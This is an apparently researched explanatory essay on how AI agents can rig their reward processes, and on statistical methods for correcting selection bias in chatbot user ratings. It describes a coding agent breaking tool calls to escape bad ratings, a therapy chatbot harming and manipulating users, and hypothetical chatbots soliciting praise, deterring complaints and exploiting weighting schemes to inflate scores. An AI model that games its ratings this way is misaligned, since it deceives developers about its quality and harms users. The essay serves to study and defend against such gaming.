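Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to give the agent the goal it would have learned by following a default policy, whatever it actually does. They compare this with telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message and put it in the envelope, but this doesn't change what the envelope would otherwise have contained. Formally, if π₀ is the default policy, the goal in each world has the probability

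P(G | w) = Σ P(h | π₀, w) × P(G | h)

where the sum runs over the histories that the default policy could produce. The agent's actual behaviour does not appear in the formula, so the process is uninfluenceable.

In the grid, the default policy is to walk to the mother. An agent that already knows her answer has no reason to ask, which saves it four moves when she would say banker. But when all four combinations are equally likely, the remedy makes the agent walk to the mother instead of the nearer father, so it scores 5.0, while the ordinary agent gives itself 5.2.

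The method makes the goal independent of the agent, but it doesn't ensure that the goal is good. If the father knew more about careers and the default was to ask the mother, the method would keep the wrong answer. The method also requires the probabilities of what would have happened without the agent's influence. The paper assumes that the agent knows them, but a chatbot's developer would have to estimate how users would have judged an answer if the chatbot had never influenced them.

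Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To avoid this, developers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is a serious limitation because developers depend on being able to correct mistakes. For example, Cursor could repair Composer's training only because it was free to change the reward.

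However, a process counts as riggable even if the agent can influence it only weakly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the mother would say banker and the father doctor, and that otherwise the parents agree, with either answer equally likely. This process is riggable, but asking the mother raises the expected reward by only 0.01 × (10 − 1) = 0.09, so a penalty of 0.1 for asking her would remove the incentive. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for "almost unriggable" processes that people can still modify, which seems more realistic than removing all influence.

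A riggable process is dangerous only if the agent can gain from rigging it. In standard RLHF, the reward model stays fixed during a round of training, so a response earns no reward for making the next reward model more lenient. Rigging is a greater concern with agents that learn to maximise rewards over a period long enough to include their developers' corrections.

### What behaviour can show about intent

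An agent can have an incentive to influence people without intending to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies people whose preferences change over time and defines such an incentive without referring to intent. An agent has an incentive to push someone towards a set of preferences if the person would most likely end up with those preferences when the agent follows the best policy for itself, but not when it does nothing. Researchers can apply this definition without knowing how the agent makes decisions.

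Inferring intent from what an agent does is much harder. Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from the combined reward an agent maximises whether its learning process was riggable. In the riggable example, this reward is 10 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father. A child who asks its mother in order to become a banker therefore behaves exactly like one whose fixed goal is to talk to its mother.

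Selective behaviour is also limited evidence of intent, because ordinary reinforcement can produce it. If Composer broke tool calls mainly on tasks it was likely to fail, it may have been trying to avoid bad ratings, but reinforcement would produce the same pattern because broken calls led to higher reward only on those tasks. Similarly, the therapy chatbot harmed the 2% of users whose reactions had rewarded harm. Either model could learn to respond differently to different cases without understanding how it is scored.

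A model's written reasoning can add some evidence. Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy chatbot write private reasoning before it replied. This reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to manipulate people for their supposed benefit. In rare cases it stated a harmful motive outright. The researchers draw no firm conclusion, because written reasoning may not reflect what produced the model's answer.

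Even a known goal can be hard to recognise from a conversation. When Jiang and colleagues told models to hide their business goal, detectors trained on openly pursued goals were barely better than guessing at identifying whether a push came from the operator (they scored 53, and guessing scores 50). Training the detectors on several styles of instruction raised their score to 84.

A developer could learn more by changing the scoring rule without further training. It could give a coding agent identical tasks, truthfully telling it in a random half that broken tool calls will count as failures and in the other half that they will be dropped. If the agent broke more calls when told they would be dropped, it would be using information about the rule, and a fixed habit couldn't explain the difference. Finding no difference would be less informative, since the agent might have ignored or disbelieved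 the statement.

The booking chatbot's move from lying to discouraging trips doesn't pass this test, because it came about through further training, which may have produced the new tactic by reinforcing whatever the filter let through. Whether an agent has learned a habit or a goal matters for predicting what it will do elsewhere. A habit of breaking tool calls would be useless in a product without tools, but an agent that aimed to avoid bad ratings could look for another way to do it.

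## Reweighting ratings by the chance that they were given

If satisfied users rate 2% of their conversations and dissatisfied users rate 6%, each rating from a satisfied user represents about 50 conversations and each rating from a dissatisfied user about 16.7. A developer who knows these rates can weight each rating by the number of conversations it represents. In the 1,000-conversation example, the 14 good ratings then represent 700 conversations and the 18 bad ones 300, which recovers the true satisfaction rate of 70%.

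This is inverse propensity weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson proposed for surveys in 1952. For N conversations, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ R_i Y_i / p_i

As before, R is 1 if the rating reaches the data, Y is the rating and p is the response propensity. A conversation adds Y/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds Y, as if every user had responded. A common variant, called self-normalised, divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. It has a small bias but often varies less from sample to sample.

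The method works only if every propensity is above zero and correct. In the example, the propensities depend on satisfaction, and the developer can't see how satisfied the silent users were. The developer can tell from the logs only that 3.2% of all conversations got a rating. Using 3.2% as every propensity gives each rating the same weight, 31.25, and the estimate goes back to 43.75%. In practice, developers estimate propensities from what they have recorded, which removes the bias only if ratings are missing at random.

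### Post-stratification

Post-stratification sorts conversations into groups, averages the ratings within each group, and combines the averages according to the groups' true sizes:

Σ π_c q_c

Here π_c is group c's share of all conversations and q_c is the average rating in that group. The earlier example of programmers and casual users, with 500 conversations in each group, used this method. The method is equivalent to inverse weighting with each group's response rate as the propensity. With rates of 1% and 5%, the weights are 100 and 20, so the 4 good ratings from programmers and 15 from casual users represent 400 + 300 = 700 satisfied users.

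Post-stratification assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users within each group are equally likely to respond. If dissatisfied users in both groups were three times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, recorded satisfaction would be 57.1% among programmers and 33.3% among casual users. Post-stratification would then give 45.2% instead of the true 70%. Dividing users into smaller groups may make the assumption more plausible, but it leaves fewer ratings in each group.

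### Doubly robust estimation

A developer can also predict every rating from the recorded information X, and then use the ratings that did arrive to correct the predictions. With m(X) as the predicted rating and p(X) as the estimated propensity, the doubly robust estimate is

(1/N) × Σ [m(X_i) + R_i (Y_i − m(X_i)) / p(X_i)]

If ratings are missing at random, the estimate is right on average when either the predictions or the propensities are right. Suppose the developer wrongly predicts 50% satisfaction for everyone but knows the two response rates. The predictions add up to 500 satisfied users. Programmers' ratings exceed the predictions by a total of 1.5, which becomes 150 after weighting, and casual users' ratings exceed them by a total of 2.5, which becomes 50. Adding both corrections to 500 gives an estimate of 700 satisfied users.

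| Predicted satisfaction (programmers, casual users) | Assumed response rates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% (wrong) | 1%, 5% (right) | 70% |
| 80%, 60% (right) | 3%, 3% (wrong) | 70% |
| 50%, 50% (wrong) | 3%, 3% (wrong) | 63.3% |

When both are wrong, the method may offer no protection, and here it returns the simple average. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested this case with simulated data in which half of the people responded. Both of their models looked sound, and the fitted values correlated at about 0.9 with those from the correct models. Yet none of the doubly robust methods they tried did better than predicting the missing values. Methods with inverse weights were especially sensitive to errors where the estimated propensities were small, and chatbot ratings have far lower propensities than the simulation's 50% average.

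### Recommender systems and hidden causes

Recommender systems had the same problem before language models did, because people mostly rate films and songs they chose themselves. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought inverse weighting to this field. On a Yahoo dataset with over 300,000 ratings of songs that users had picked, weighting cut the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 1.89 to 0.99. The researchers could measure this because 5,400 users had also each rated ten randomly chosen songs. On a smaller dataset of coat ratings, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09.

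The two tests estimated propensities differently. For the coats, the researchers used recorded characteristics such as a shopper's age and the type of coat. For the songs, they set aside 5% of the random ratings and applied Bayes' rule:

P(R = 1 | Y) = P(Y | R = 1) × P(R = 1) / P(Y)

In the 1,000-conversation example, the propensity of satisfied users is 0.4375 × 0.032 / 0.7 = 0.02. But this calculation requires the true satisfaction rate, 70%, which is what the developer wanted to find out. The method is still useful for recommendations, because one small random sample supplies weights for predicting many users' tastes in many songs. A chatbot developer could similarly use one sample to compare many behaviours, but only if the chatbot's behaviour doesn't affect which users respond.

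Later work examined causes of missing ratings that nobody records, such as a user's income. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations*, proved that inverse weighting and doubly robust estimates stay biased when such causes exist, even if both models fit the recorded information perfectly. The bias can be large, as the 1,000-conversation example shows. Suppose the developer happens to predict the correct 70% for every conversation and uses the recorded response rate of 3.2%. The 14 good ratings are each 0.3 above the prediction and the 18 bad ones are each 0.7 below it, so the correction is (4.2 − 12.6) / 0.032 = −262.5 users. This lowers the estimate from the correct 70% to 43.75%.

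Li and colleagues propose collecting a few ratings on randomly chosen items and adjusting the weights until the error on the ordinary ratings matches the error on the random ones. Li (2026), in *PUID*, needs no random ratings, but assumes a limit on how far each true propensity lies from its estimate and trains against the worst case within that limit. The limit is tighter where recorded features predict well which items a user encounters. However, *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that this kind of sensitivity analysis can't guarantee an unbiased result.

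### Reward models trained on selective feedback

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* extends these corrections to signals such as copying an answer. A copy happens only if the user likes the answer and is inclined to act on it, so a missing copy is ambiguous. The method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to estimate the chance y that a user likes a response and another to estimate the chance t that the user would act. If the user doesn't copy the response, the chance that they liked it anyway is

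y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

For a response with y = 60% and t = 10%, this is 57%, so the missing copy barely counts against it. With t = 90%, this falls to 13%. Training alternates between calculating these probabilities and updating the two models.

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets that already had a label for every response. They made each response's chance of drawing a reaction depend on whether its label was positive, then hid everything except the positive responses that drew one. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a reward model explains.

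| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain inverse weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer, and the doubly robust method did worse on two of the three datasets. Both treated every missing copy as dislike, so they corrected for selection but kept false negatives in the data. Existing methods that allow for users who approve without reacting, but not for differences in the chance of a reaction, scored as high as 0.28, 0.48 and 0.75 on the three datasets. Most of ImplicitRM's advantage over no correction therefore seems to come from how it handles missing reactions.

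The team also used the reward models to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model scored 0.77 on the safety benchmark WildGuardMix when trained with the uncorrected reward model and 0.88 when trained with ImplicitRM.

The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimates of who liked a response and who would act are correct. Data on copying alone can't confirm this, because the copying rate is only the product of the two chances. If 60% of users like a response and 10% of those would copy it, it gets copied 6% of the time. The rate is the same if 10% like it and 60% of those would copy it. The method's good results show that it separated the two chances fairly well in these simulations, where the researchers had set the chance of a reaction.

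In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues use propensities to reweight clicks, copies and upvotes, and add a second correction for feedback that misstates what the user thought. They report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, another safety benchmark. These figures reflect both corrections together, so they don't show how much reweighting contributed. The two projects also aren't independent, because they share several researchers, including Haoxuan Li, first author on the 2023 paper about hidden causes in recommendations.

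### A Bayesian estimate of true quality

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* tries to estimate a chatbot's overall quality when dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. For each topic, the developer has two counts, good ratings and bad ratings, but three unknowns: true satisfaction and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Many combinations of the three fit the counts equally well, so the developer needs information from another source. One such source is a shadow variable, which is related to satisfaction but has no direct effect on who responds. Morandi and Viswanathan use a prior, a range of plausible values that a Bayesian model combines with the data.

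The researchers took 20,000 responses from UltraFeedback, counted a response as satisfactory if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10, and used software to group the prompts by topic. They dropped about half of the responses because these fitted no topic. For the rest, they simulated users who always rated honestly but didn't always give a rating. Satisfied users in each topic gave a rating between 2% and 12% of the time. Dissatisfied users did so more often, by a factor that varied between topics up to a set maximum.

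The successful version of the model had two priors. One put the response rate of satisfied users at around 7%, and the other put dissatisfied users' rate at around 2.5 times that. Neither prior was about quality. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was from the true quality of 62.5%.

| Maximum ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | Simple average | Weighting by topic | Bayesian model with both priors |
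|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The Bayesian model's estimates are off by 4 to 13 points throughout. The simple average is off by 25 to 43 points according to the paper's abstract, but by 2.5 to 43 in its detailed results. When satisfaction had no effect on who responded, the simple average was closer to the truth than the Bayesian model, because the model's priors corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

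With weak priors, the four other Bayesian models were off by 22 to 33 points at a maximum ratio of 10. Those with the narrowest intervals could be badly wrong. In 50 repeated simulations, the 95% interval of a model that ignored satisfaction's effect on response never contained the true quality. The interval of the model with both priors contained it every time, but was typically about 40 points wide. That width reflects the uncertainty, but it is too large to distinguish a chatbot that satisfies 70% of its users from one that satisfies 60%.

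The priors also suited the simulation unusually well. The average of 2% and 12% is exactly 7%, and with a maximum ratio of 10, the typical ratio in the simulation was about 3.2, not far from 2.5. A developer would have to find such values for a real product. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest starting from the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down and assuming that about half of all users are satisfied. In the 1,000-conversation example, this puts satisfied users' response rate at 2.8%, so the 14 good ratings represent 500 satisfied users, which is the 50% that was assumed. The researchers argue that wide priors allow for such errors, but for a single topic, a developer can't tell from the same counts in which direction the prior is wrong.

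### Propensities near zero

Weighting makes an estimate less precise because a few ratings can dominate it. If w is the weight of a rating, the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the 1,000-conversation example, 14 ratings have a weight of 50 and 18 have a weight of 16.7, so n_eff = 1,000² / 40,000 = 25. The 32 weighted ratings give an estimate about as precise as 25 equally weighted ones would. Unlike Meng's measure of the same name, this one covers only random variation and does not include any remaining bias.

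An agent that suppresses complaints can make the reweighted estimate much noisier. Suppose only 0.1% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, and the developer knows this rate. Each bad rating then has a weight of 1,000. Among 300 dissatisfied users, there is a 74% chance that nobody leaves a rating, in which case the self-normalised estimate of satisfaction is 100%. If one does, and there are 14 good ratings with a total weight of 700, the estimate is 700 / 1,700, or 41%. Even with correct weights, a single batch of ratings gives almost no information about the true rate of 70%.

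*Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) warns that the usual confidence intervals probably fail when some weights are very large relative to the number of observations. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting an estimate if its effective sample size is below 1% of the actual one. This rule would not help here. With one bad rating, the effective size is 2.8 out of 15, or 19%. With none, all 14 ratings have equal weight, so the effective size is 14 out of 14, even though the estimate is off by 30 points. The formula uses only the ratings that were given, so it leaves out the large weight a missing bad rating would have had.

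Developers can cap the weights to limit the damage, but this brings back some bias. With a cap of 100, the 300 dissatisfied users count as 30 on average, and estimated satisfaction is about 96%. If the propensity is zero, as it was for the broken tool calls that Cursor discarded, no weight can recover the missing ratings.

### Weights that go stale

Suppose the developer correctly measures propensities of 2% for satisfied users and 6% for dissatisfied ones, but further training then makes the chatbot ask for ratings after good conversations, as in the earlier example, and 10% of satisfied users respond. The old weights count its 70 good ratings as 3,500 satisfied users and its 18 bad ones as 300 dissatisfied users. The self-normalised estimate is therefore 3,500 / 3,800, or 92%, although true satisfaction is still 70%. Updating the weight for good ratings to 10 would correct the estimate.

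Schnabel and colleagues show that when the propensity used, p̂, differs from the true propensity, p, a conversation counts p/p̂ times on average. Here each satisfied user counts five times. A worse chatbot that satisfies 600 users and asks in the same way would score 88% with the old weights, compared with 70% for the better chatbot that doesn't ask.

The developer can catch this error by adding up the weights, which should come to about 1,000, the number of conversations, but here come to 3,800. But the check can fail if one response rate rises while the other falls. If 2.4% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, the developer can expect about 17 good ratings and 9 bad ones. The old weights turn these into 850 and 150, which add up to 1,000, and the developer estimates that 85% of users are satisfied.

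Bayesian priors can become outdated in the same way. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that their priors carry over to new versions of a model as long as the feedback buttons stay the same, because the priors describe how people use the buttons. This is reasonable if the model doesn't affect who clicks, but in this example the response rate of dissatisfied users falls from 3 times that of satisfied users to 0.6 times, with the same buttons. Morandi and Viswanathan's design also includes an alarm, not yet tested, for changes in a topic's ratings. It could go off here, but an improvement in the chatbot could equally set it off.

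Updating the ratings' weights with every release would solve the problem in principle. But Cursor updates Composer as often as every five hours, so it would have to find out several times a day how satisfied the users who gave no rating were.

### A propensity model that training can exploit

The correction itself can become a way to raise the score. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, studied a version of this in systems that learn from old logs, where each logged action gets a weight equal to the new policy's chance of taking it divided by the old policy's chance. Suppose the old policy chose at random between two actions in 100 different situations, and every action earned a reward of 1. If a new policy repeats all 100 logged choices, each gets a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, so the policy's estimated average reward is 2, although no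 policy can average more than 1.

Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting and propose the self-normalised estimate as a remedy. In the example, it divides 200 by 200 and gives the correct answer. But *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) found that this remedy can fail too. When the actions are numbers and the old policy tried only a limited range, a new policy can shrink the sum of the weights by moving towards actions outside that range. This raises the estimate, although the logs contain no evidence that those actions are good.

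A chatbot could exploit a propensity model more directly, because the model's input may include the chatbot's response. Suppose a response has a 60% chance of pleasing the user (y = 60%) before we know whether it was copied. If it isn't copied, ImplicitRM's formula lowers that chance to 13% if people usually copy what they like, but only to 57% if they rarely do. Training on these values could favour answering factual questions in a chatty style that nobody is expected to copy, since answers that fail to please the user would then be penalised less.

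Post-stratification has a similar weakness. In the example with programmers and casual users, suppose the chatbot adds a line of code to each of the 300 casual conversations that are going well, so the developer's software labels them as programming. The 15 good ratings from these conversations now get a weight of 100 instead of 20, and estimated satisfaction rises from 70% to 86%. Recalculating the response rate for each label lowers the estimate only to 76%, because the programming group now includes 300 satisfied casual users, who rate more often than programmers do.

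The developer could prevent this by grouping conversations by the user's first message, which the chatbot can't change, and the estimate would return to 70%. But propensities based only on what happened before the chatbot replied can't reflect how its replies affect who gives ratings, so they would not correct for a chatbot that asks only its satisfied users for ratings.

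## Estimates when silence depends on the missing rating

A developer who doesn't know why users stay silent can't work out from the ratings how satisfied they are. In the 1,000-conversation example, the developer sees 14 good ratings, 18 bad ones and 968 silent users. If s is the true share of satisfied users, and p_G and p_B are the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, then

s × p_G = 0.014

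(1 − s) × p_B = 0.018

These are two equations with three unknowns. They hold if 70% of users are satisfied and the response rates are 2% and 6%, but also if 20% are satisfied and the rates are 7% and 2.25%. Every value of s between 1.4% and 98.2% has a matching pair of response rates. To narrow the range, the developer needs an assumption about silence or another kind of data.

### Worst-case bounds

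The range from 1.4% to 98.2% requires no assumption about who stays silent. The economist Charles Manski pointed out in 1989 that an analyst can bound an average in this way whenever the missing answers have a known minimum and maximum. With a yes-or-no rating, the width of the range equals the nonresponse rate, here 96.8%.

These bounds are too wide to rank two chatbots. A second chatbot that satisfies 600 users and has the same response rates would have bounds of 1.2% and 97.6%. The first could therefore be anywhere from 97 percentage points better to 96.2 points worse.

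The bounds remain wide even when about half of people respond. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examines an official survey about the Norwegian labour market during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Of the people invited online, 47% completed it. The worst-case bounds put employment before the lockdown between 30% and 83%. Government records, which covered everyone in the sample, showed that the true figure was 57%.

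An assumption about the direction of the bias narrows the range. If dissatisfied users are at least as likely to respond as satisfied ones, true satisfaction in the 1,000-conversation example is at least 43.75%. If they are also at most four times as likely to respond, true satisfaction is at most 75.7%. But an agent can make such an assumption false. When the chatbot asks for ratings after good conversations, it gets 70 good ratings and 18 bad ones. The first assumption then implies that at least 79.5% of users are satisfied, although the true figure is still 70%.

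A similar assumption failed in Norway even though no agent was there to undermine it. The data suggested that people with jobs and higher earnings were less willing to respond, so Dutz and colleagues tried assuming that nonrespondents had higher employment and earnings than respondents. Bounds based on assumptions of this kind missed the true value for all six outcomes they checked.

### Trimming the extra respondents

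A developer who only wants to know whether a new version is better can use an A/B test and a method from *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2009). Lee studied whether Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised wages. A randomised trial had given some applicants access to the programme and refused it to others. But only people with jobs have wages, and the programme could change who had a job.

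Lee's method assumes that the programme moves everyone's chance of employment in the same direction, or leaves it unchanged. If the programme raises employment, the workers in the group with access include everyone who would have worked anyway, plus some extra workers. An analyst can calculate how many extra workers there are but can't identify them. The method therefore calculates that group's average wage twice, once without that many of the highest wages and once without that many of the lowest, and compares each result with the other group's average.

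The same calculation works for ratings. Leaving chance aside, suppose that an old version of a chatbot gets 20 ratings from 1,000 users, 12 of them good, while a new version gets 25 ratings from another 1,000, 18 of them good. If everyone who would rate the old version would also rate the new one, 5 of the 25 ratings come from people who would not have rated the old version. If those five are all good, 13 of the other 20 are good, or 65%. If they are all bad, 18 of the other 20 are good, or 90%. The old version's figure is 60%, so the improvement is between 5 and 30 points among people who would rate whichever version they used, a small minority of users.

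For Job Corps, the method put the effect on wages 90 weeks after the trial began between 4.2% and 4.3%, although 54% of people had no wage to measure. At the end of four years, Lee's bounds were −3.7% and 11.2%, while worst-case bounds were −75% and 80%. The week-90 interval is narrow because almost equal shares of the two groups had jobs, which left hardly anything to trim. Equal shares could also arise if the programme had helped some people into work and kept as many others out of it, but the method assumes this did not happen.

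An agent that solicits praise and deters complaints raises the response rate among satisfied users and lowers it among dissatisfied ones. The table compares the chatbot from the 1,000-conversation example, which received 14 good ratings and 18 bad ones, with new versions that leave every user exactly as satisfied as before, so the true effect on satisfaction is zero in every row.

| What the new version does | Good ratings | Bad ratings | Lee's bounds on the improvement |
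|---|---|---|---|
| Solicits praise | 70 | 18 | 0 to 56.25 points |
| Deters complaints | 14 | 6 | 0 to 60 points |
| Does both | 70 | 6 | 37.5 to 56.25 points |
| Does both, with less solicitation | 26 | 6 | 37.5 points exactly |

The bounds stay correct under either tactic alone, but under both they indicate an improvement of at least 37.5 points that did not happen. The last row is the most misleading because both versions get 32 ratings, which leaves nothing to trim. The bounds therefore shrink to a single wrong number, and the unchanged response rate gives no sign of the error.

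### Selection models and randomised incentives

With the selection model that the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s, an analyst can go further and estimate the average for everyone. The analyst estimates how answers change as less willing people respond, then extends the pattern to people who never do. This requires something that changes whether people respond but not what they would say. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* calls randomised incentives the ideal choice. It applies the idea to HIV testing in rural South Africa, where the survey handed out food vouchers in a way plausibly unrelated to the outcome, though not explicitly randomised.

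A chatbot developer could offer a random 1,000 users a small gift for responding and offer another random 1,000 nothing. Imagine that 100 users respond without the offer, 50 of them satisfied, and 200 respond with it, 104 of them satisfied. The two groups are alike except for the offer, so if the difference between 50% and 52% is too large to be chance, willingness to respond is related to satisfaction. If everyone who would respond without the gift would also respond with it, the developer can also infer that 104 − 50 = 54 of the 100 extra respondents were satisfied.

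Satisfaction is 50% in the tenth of users most willing to rate and 54% in the next tenth, and the other 80% of users are unobserved. If satisfaction keeps rising by four points per tenth, it reaches 86% in the last tenth and averages 68% overall. If it stays at 54% after the second tenth, the average is 53.6%. The data fit both patterns equally well. Heckman's standard model resolves this by assuming that willingness and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, which fixes the shape of the curve relating satisfaction to willingness.

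The Norwegian survey tested this approach. Statistics Norway had randomly offered people a chance of between 0% and 10% of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation was 45.7% with no incentive and 51.6% with the highest incentives. In the high-incentive group, 10.4% of respondents said they had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 7.5% in the group without an incentive. This difference revealed nonresponse bias without the use of government records, but correcting the bias was much harder.

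| Method | Employment before the lockdown |
|---|---|
| Government records | 57% |
| Average of respondents with no incentive | 63% |
| Average of respondents with a high incentive | 68% |
| Worst-case bounds | 30% to 83% |
| Worst-case bounds using the incentives | 34% to 83% |
| Selection model with a straight-line trend | 77% |
| Heckman's selection model | 83% |

Higher incentives raised participation but made the bias worse, and both selection models did worse than the simple averages. Dutz and colleagues explain this by noting that some nonrespondents saw the invitation and decided it wasn't worth their time, while others never saw it. People who responded early only because of the incentive had earned about $6,800 a month before the lockdown, compared with $3,700 for those who responded early without one and about $3,200 for those who needed a late reminder. A model estimated from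 the incentives alone therefore treats all nonrespondents as busy and well paid.

The researchers therefore built a model with two separate reasons for silence. It used the reminders as well as the incentives, and assumed that 40% of people never saw an invitation, a figure chosen with advice from Statistics Norway. In its most detailed version, it estimated that 16.5% of people had suffered a large loss of earnings, when the true figure was 16.2%. But it put average monthly earnings before the lockdown between $4,171 and $4,376, when the true average was $3,096. The simple average of respondents without an incentive was closer, at $3,666.

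Chatbot users also have at least two reasons for silence. Some ignore the thumbs buttons, and others close the window before they can use them. Incentives may also affect ratings, although they didn't affect the Norwegian answers. Those respondents' statements about unemployment benefits matched the records 98% of the time, but they were reporting a fact, whereas a gift could make someone rate a chatbot more kindly. A chatbot that can tell which users have an offer could also raise their ratings by giving them better service. The offer would then change users' satisfaction as well as whether they respond, and the method would no longer be valid.

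### What silence revealed on eBay

Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, inferred information from silence without using an incentive to rate. They studied 51,062 eBay rare-coin auctions from 2002, when buyers and sellers could rate each other. Buyers left a rating after 68% of auctions, and 99% of those ratings were positive.

Two ratings of the same sale make it possible to estimate how often unhappy people stay silent. In a simplified example with invented numbers, buyers praise the seller in 450 sales and complain in 50. The sellers react as follows:

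| Buyer's rating | Seller praises | Seller complains | Seller stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 336 | 6 | 108 |
| Complaint | 16 | 6 | 28 |

Sellers are silent more often after a complaint, when they are more likely to be unhappy themselves. If each seller's praise represents x satisfied sellers and each complaint represents y dissatisfied ones, then

336x + 6y = 450

16x + 6y = 50

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 320x = 400, so x is 1.25 and y is 5. Satisfied sellers therefore leave a rating 80% of the time and dissatisfied ones 20% of the time. The developer of a rating system could use these rates as weights without guessing them.

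This calculation requires people to report honestly or stay silent. Dellarocas and Wood proved that without restrictions of this sort, the true outcomes can't be worked out from the ratings. The calculation also assumes that one side's rating doesn't affect the other's. On eBay it did, so their full model used the order and timing of ratings to account for this effect. Praise from the seller more than tripled the rate at which satisfied buyers then praised the seller, and cut the rate at which mildly dissatisfied buyers left a neutral rating by almost two thirds.

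| Buyer's experience | Estimated share of buyers | Chance of leaving a rating if the seller hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% |

The estimate of 79% is more believable than 99%, but its 95% interval, 78.3% to 79.6%, makes it look more certain than it is. Buyers left only 163 neutral ratings, and in the model, these represent about 10,400 mildly dissatisfied buyers. Much of the evidence comes from auctions in which neither side left a rating. If buyers and sellers had decided independently whether to rate, this would have happened in about 7% of auctions, but it happened in 11.8%. Shared disappointment could explain the excess, but so could anything else that makes both sides less likely to rate, such as a very cheap coin. Dellarocas and Wood had no record of true satisfaction to check the estimate against.

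Later figures support the idea that unhappy buyers often stayed silent. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) reports that in October 2011, 0.39% of American transactions received negative feedback, while buyers or sellers formally disputed 1%. People open disputes only over serious problems, so the dispute rate can't confirm that a fifth of buyers were mildly dissatisfied. Biased ratings may still help buyers tell sellers apart. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) fits a model to eBay data and finds that after 25 transactions, buyers could identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time.

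Most chatbots don't rate their users, so their conversations have no second rater like the other trader on eBay. A company could look for another judge of the same conversation, such as a support worker who handles the case afterwards. The eBay method could then work even if a chatbot solicits praise only from satisfied users, because the method estimates response rates anew from each dataset. It would fail if the chatbot asked both judges for a rating in the same conversations, because whether they both responded or both stayed silent would then depend partly on the chatbot's requests.

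### The next state as a shadow variable

Wei and colleagues don't need a second rating because they use a later outcome as a shadow variable. A shadow variable is related to the rating but has no direct effect on whether the rating arrives, which is the reverse of an incentive. In medicine, a patient who feels worse may skip a quality-of-life questionnaire, but the next blood test still goes into the record. For a chatbot, the shadow variable might be whether the user returns the next day.

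Suppose that among users who left a rating, 80% of the satisfied ones returned and 30% of the dissatisfied ones did. These rates are correct even if dissatisfied users are far more likely to rate, because the developer calculates them separately for each kind of user. The method then looks for two scores, one for returning and one for not returning, that average 1 for satisfied users and 0 for dissatisfied users:

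0.8 × b(returns) + 0.2 × b(doesn't return) = 1

0.3 × b(returns) + 0.7 × b(doesn't return) = 0

The solution is a score of 1.4 for each user who returns and −0.6 for each who does not. Wei and colleagues call such a rule a bridge function. In the 1,000-conversation example, 650 users would return (560 satisfied and 90 dissatisfied) and 350 would not. The scores add up to 650 × 1.4 − 350 × 0.6 = 700, the true number of satisfied users.

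The general version deals with tasks of several steps. If s is the situation, a the action, s′ the next situation and Y the rating, the bridge function has to satisfy

E[b(s, a, s′) | s, a, Y] = Y

The method first learns the bridge function from the cases with ratings. It then replaces each missing rating with the bridge function's score. Working backwards from the last step of the task, it adds the expected value of later steps to estimate each action's value under the policy the developer wants to evaluate. Finally, it averages these values over the starting situations to estimate how well that policy would do, using data that another policy collected.

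Wei and colleagues proved that this recovers the policy's true value under several assumptions. The next situation must carry enough information about the rating. If satisfied and dissatisfied users returned equally often, the two equations above would have no solution, and if the rates were 66% and 64%, a tiny error in either would make the estimate badly wrong. Every outcome must also have some chance of being seen. Finally, given the situation, the action and the rating, the next situation must not depend on whether the rating arrived.

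In simulations with 20%, 40% and 80% of rewards missing, the method had smaller errors than four alternatives when the reward was a curved, bounded function of the situation. With a simpler linear reward and 80% missing, two of the alternatives were competitive. The researchers also tested the method on hospital records of 13,943 patients with sepsis, using the improvement in a standard organ failure score over four hours as the reward. The records contained every reward, so the researchers hid some, mostly the bad ones, and compared the estimates with those from the complete data.

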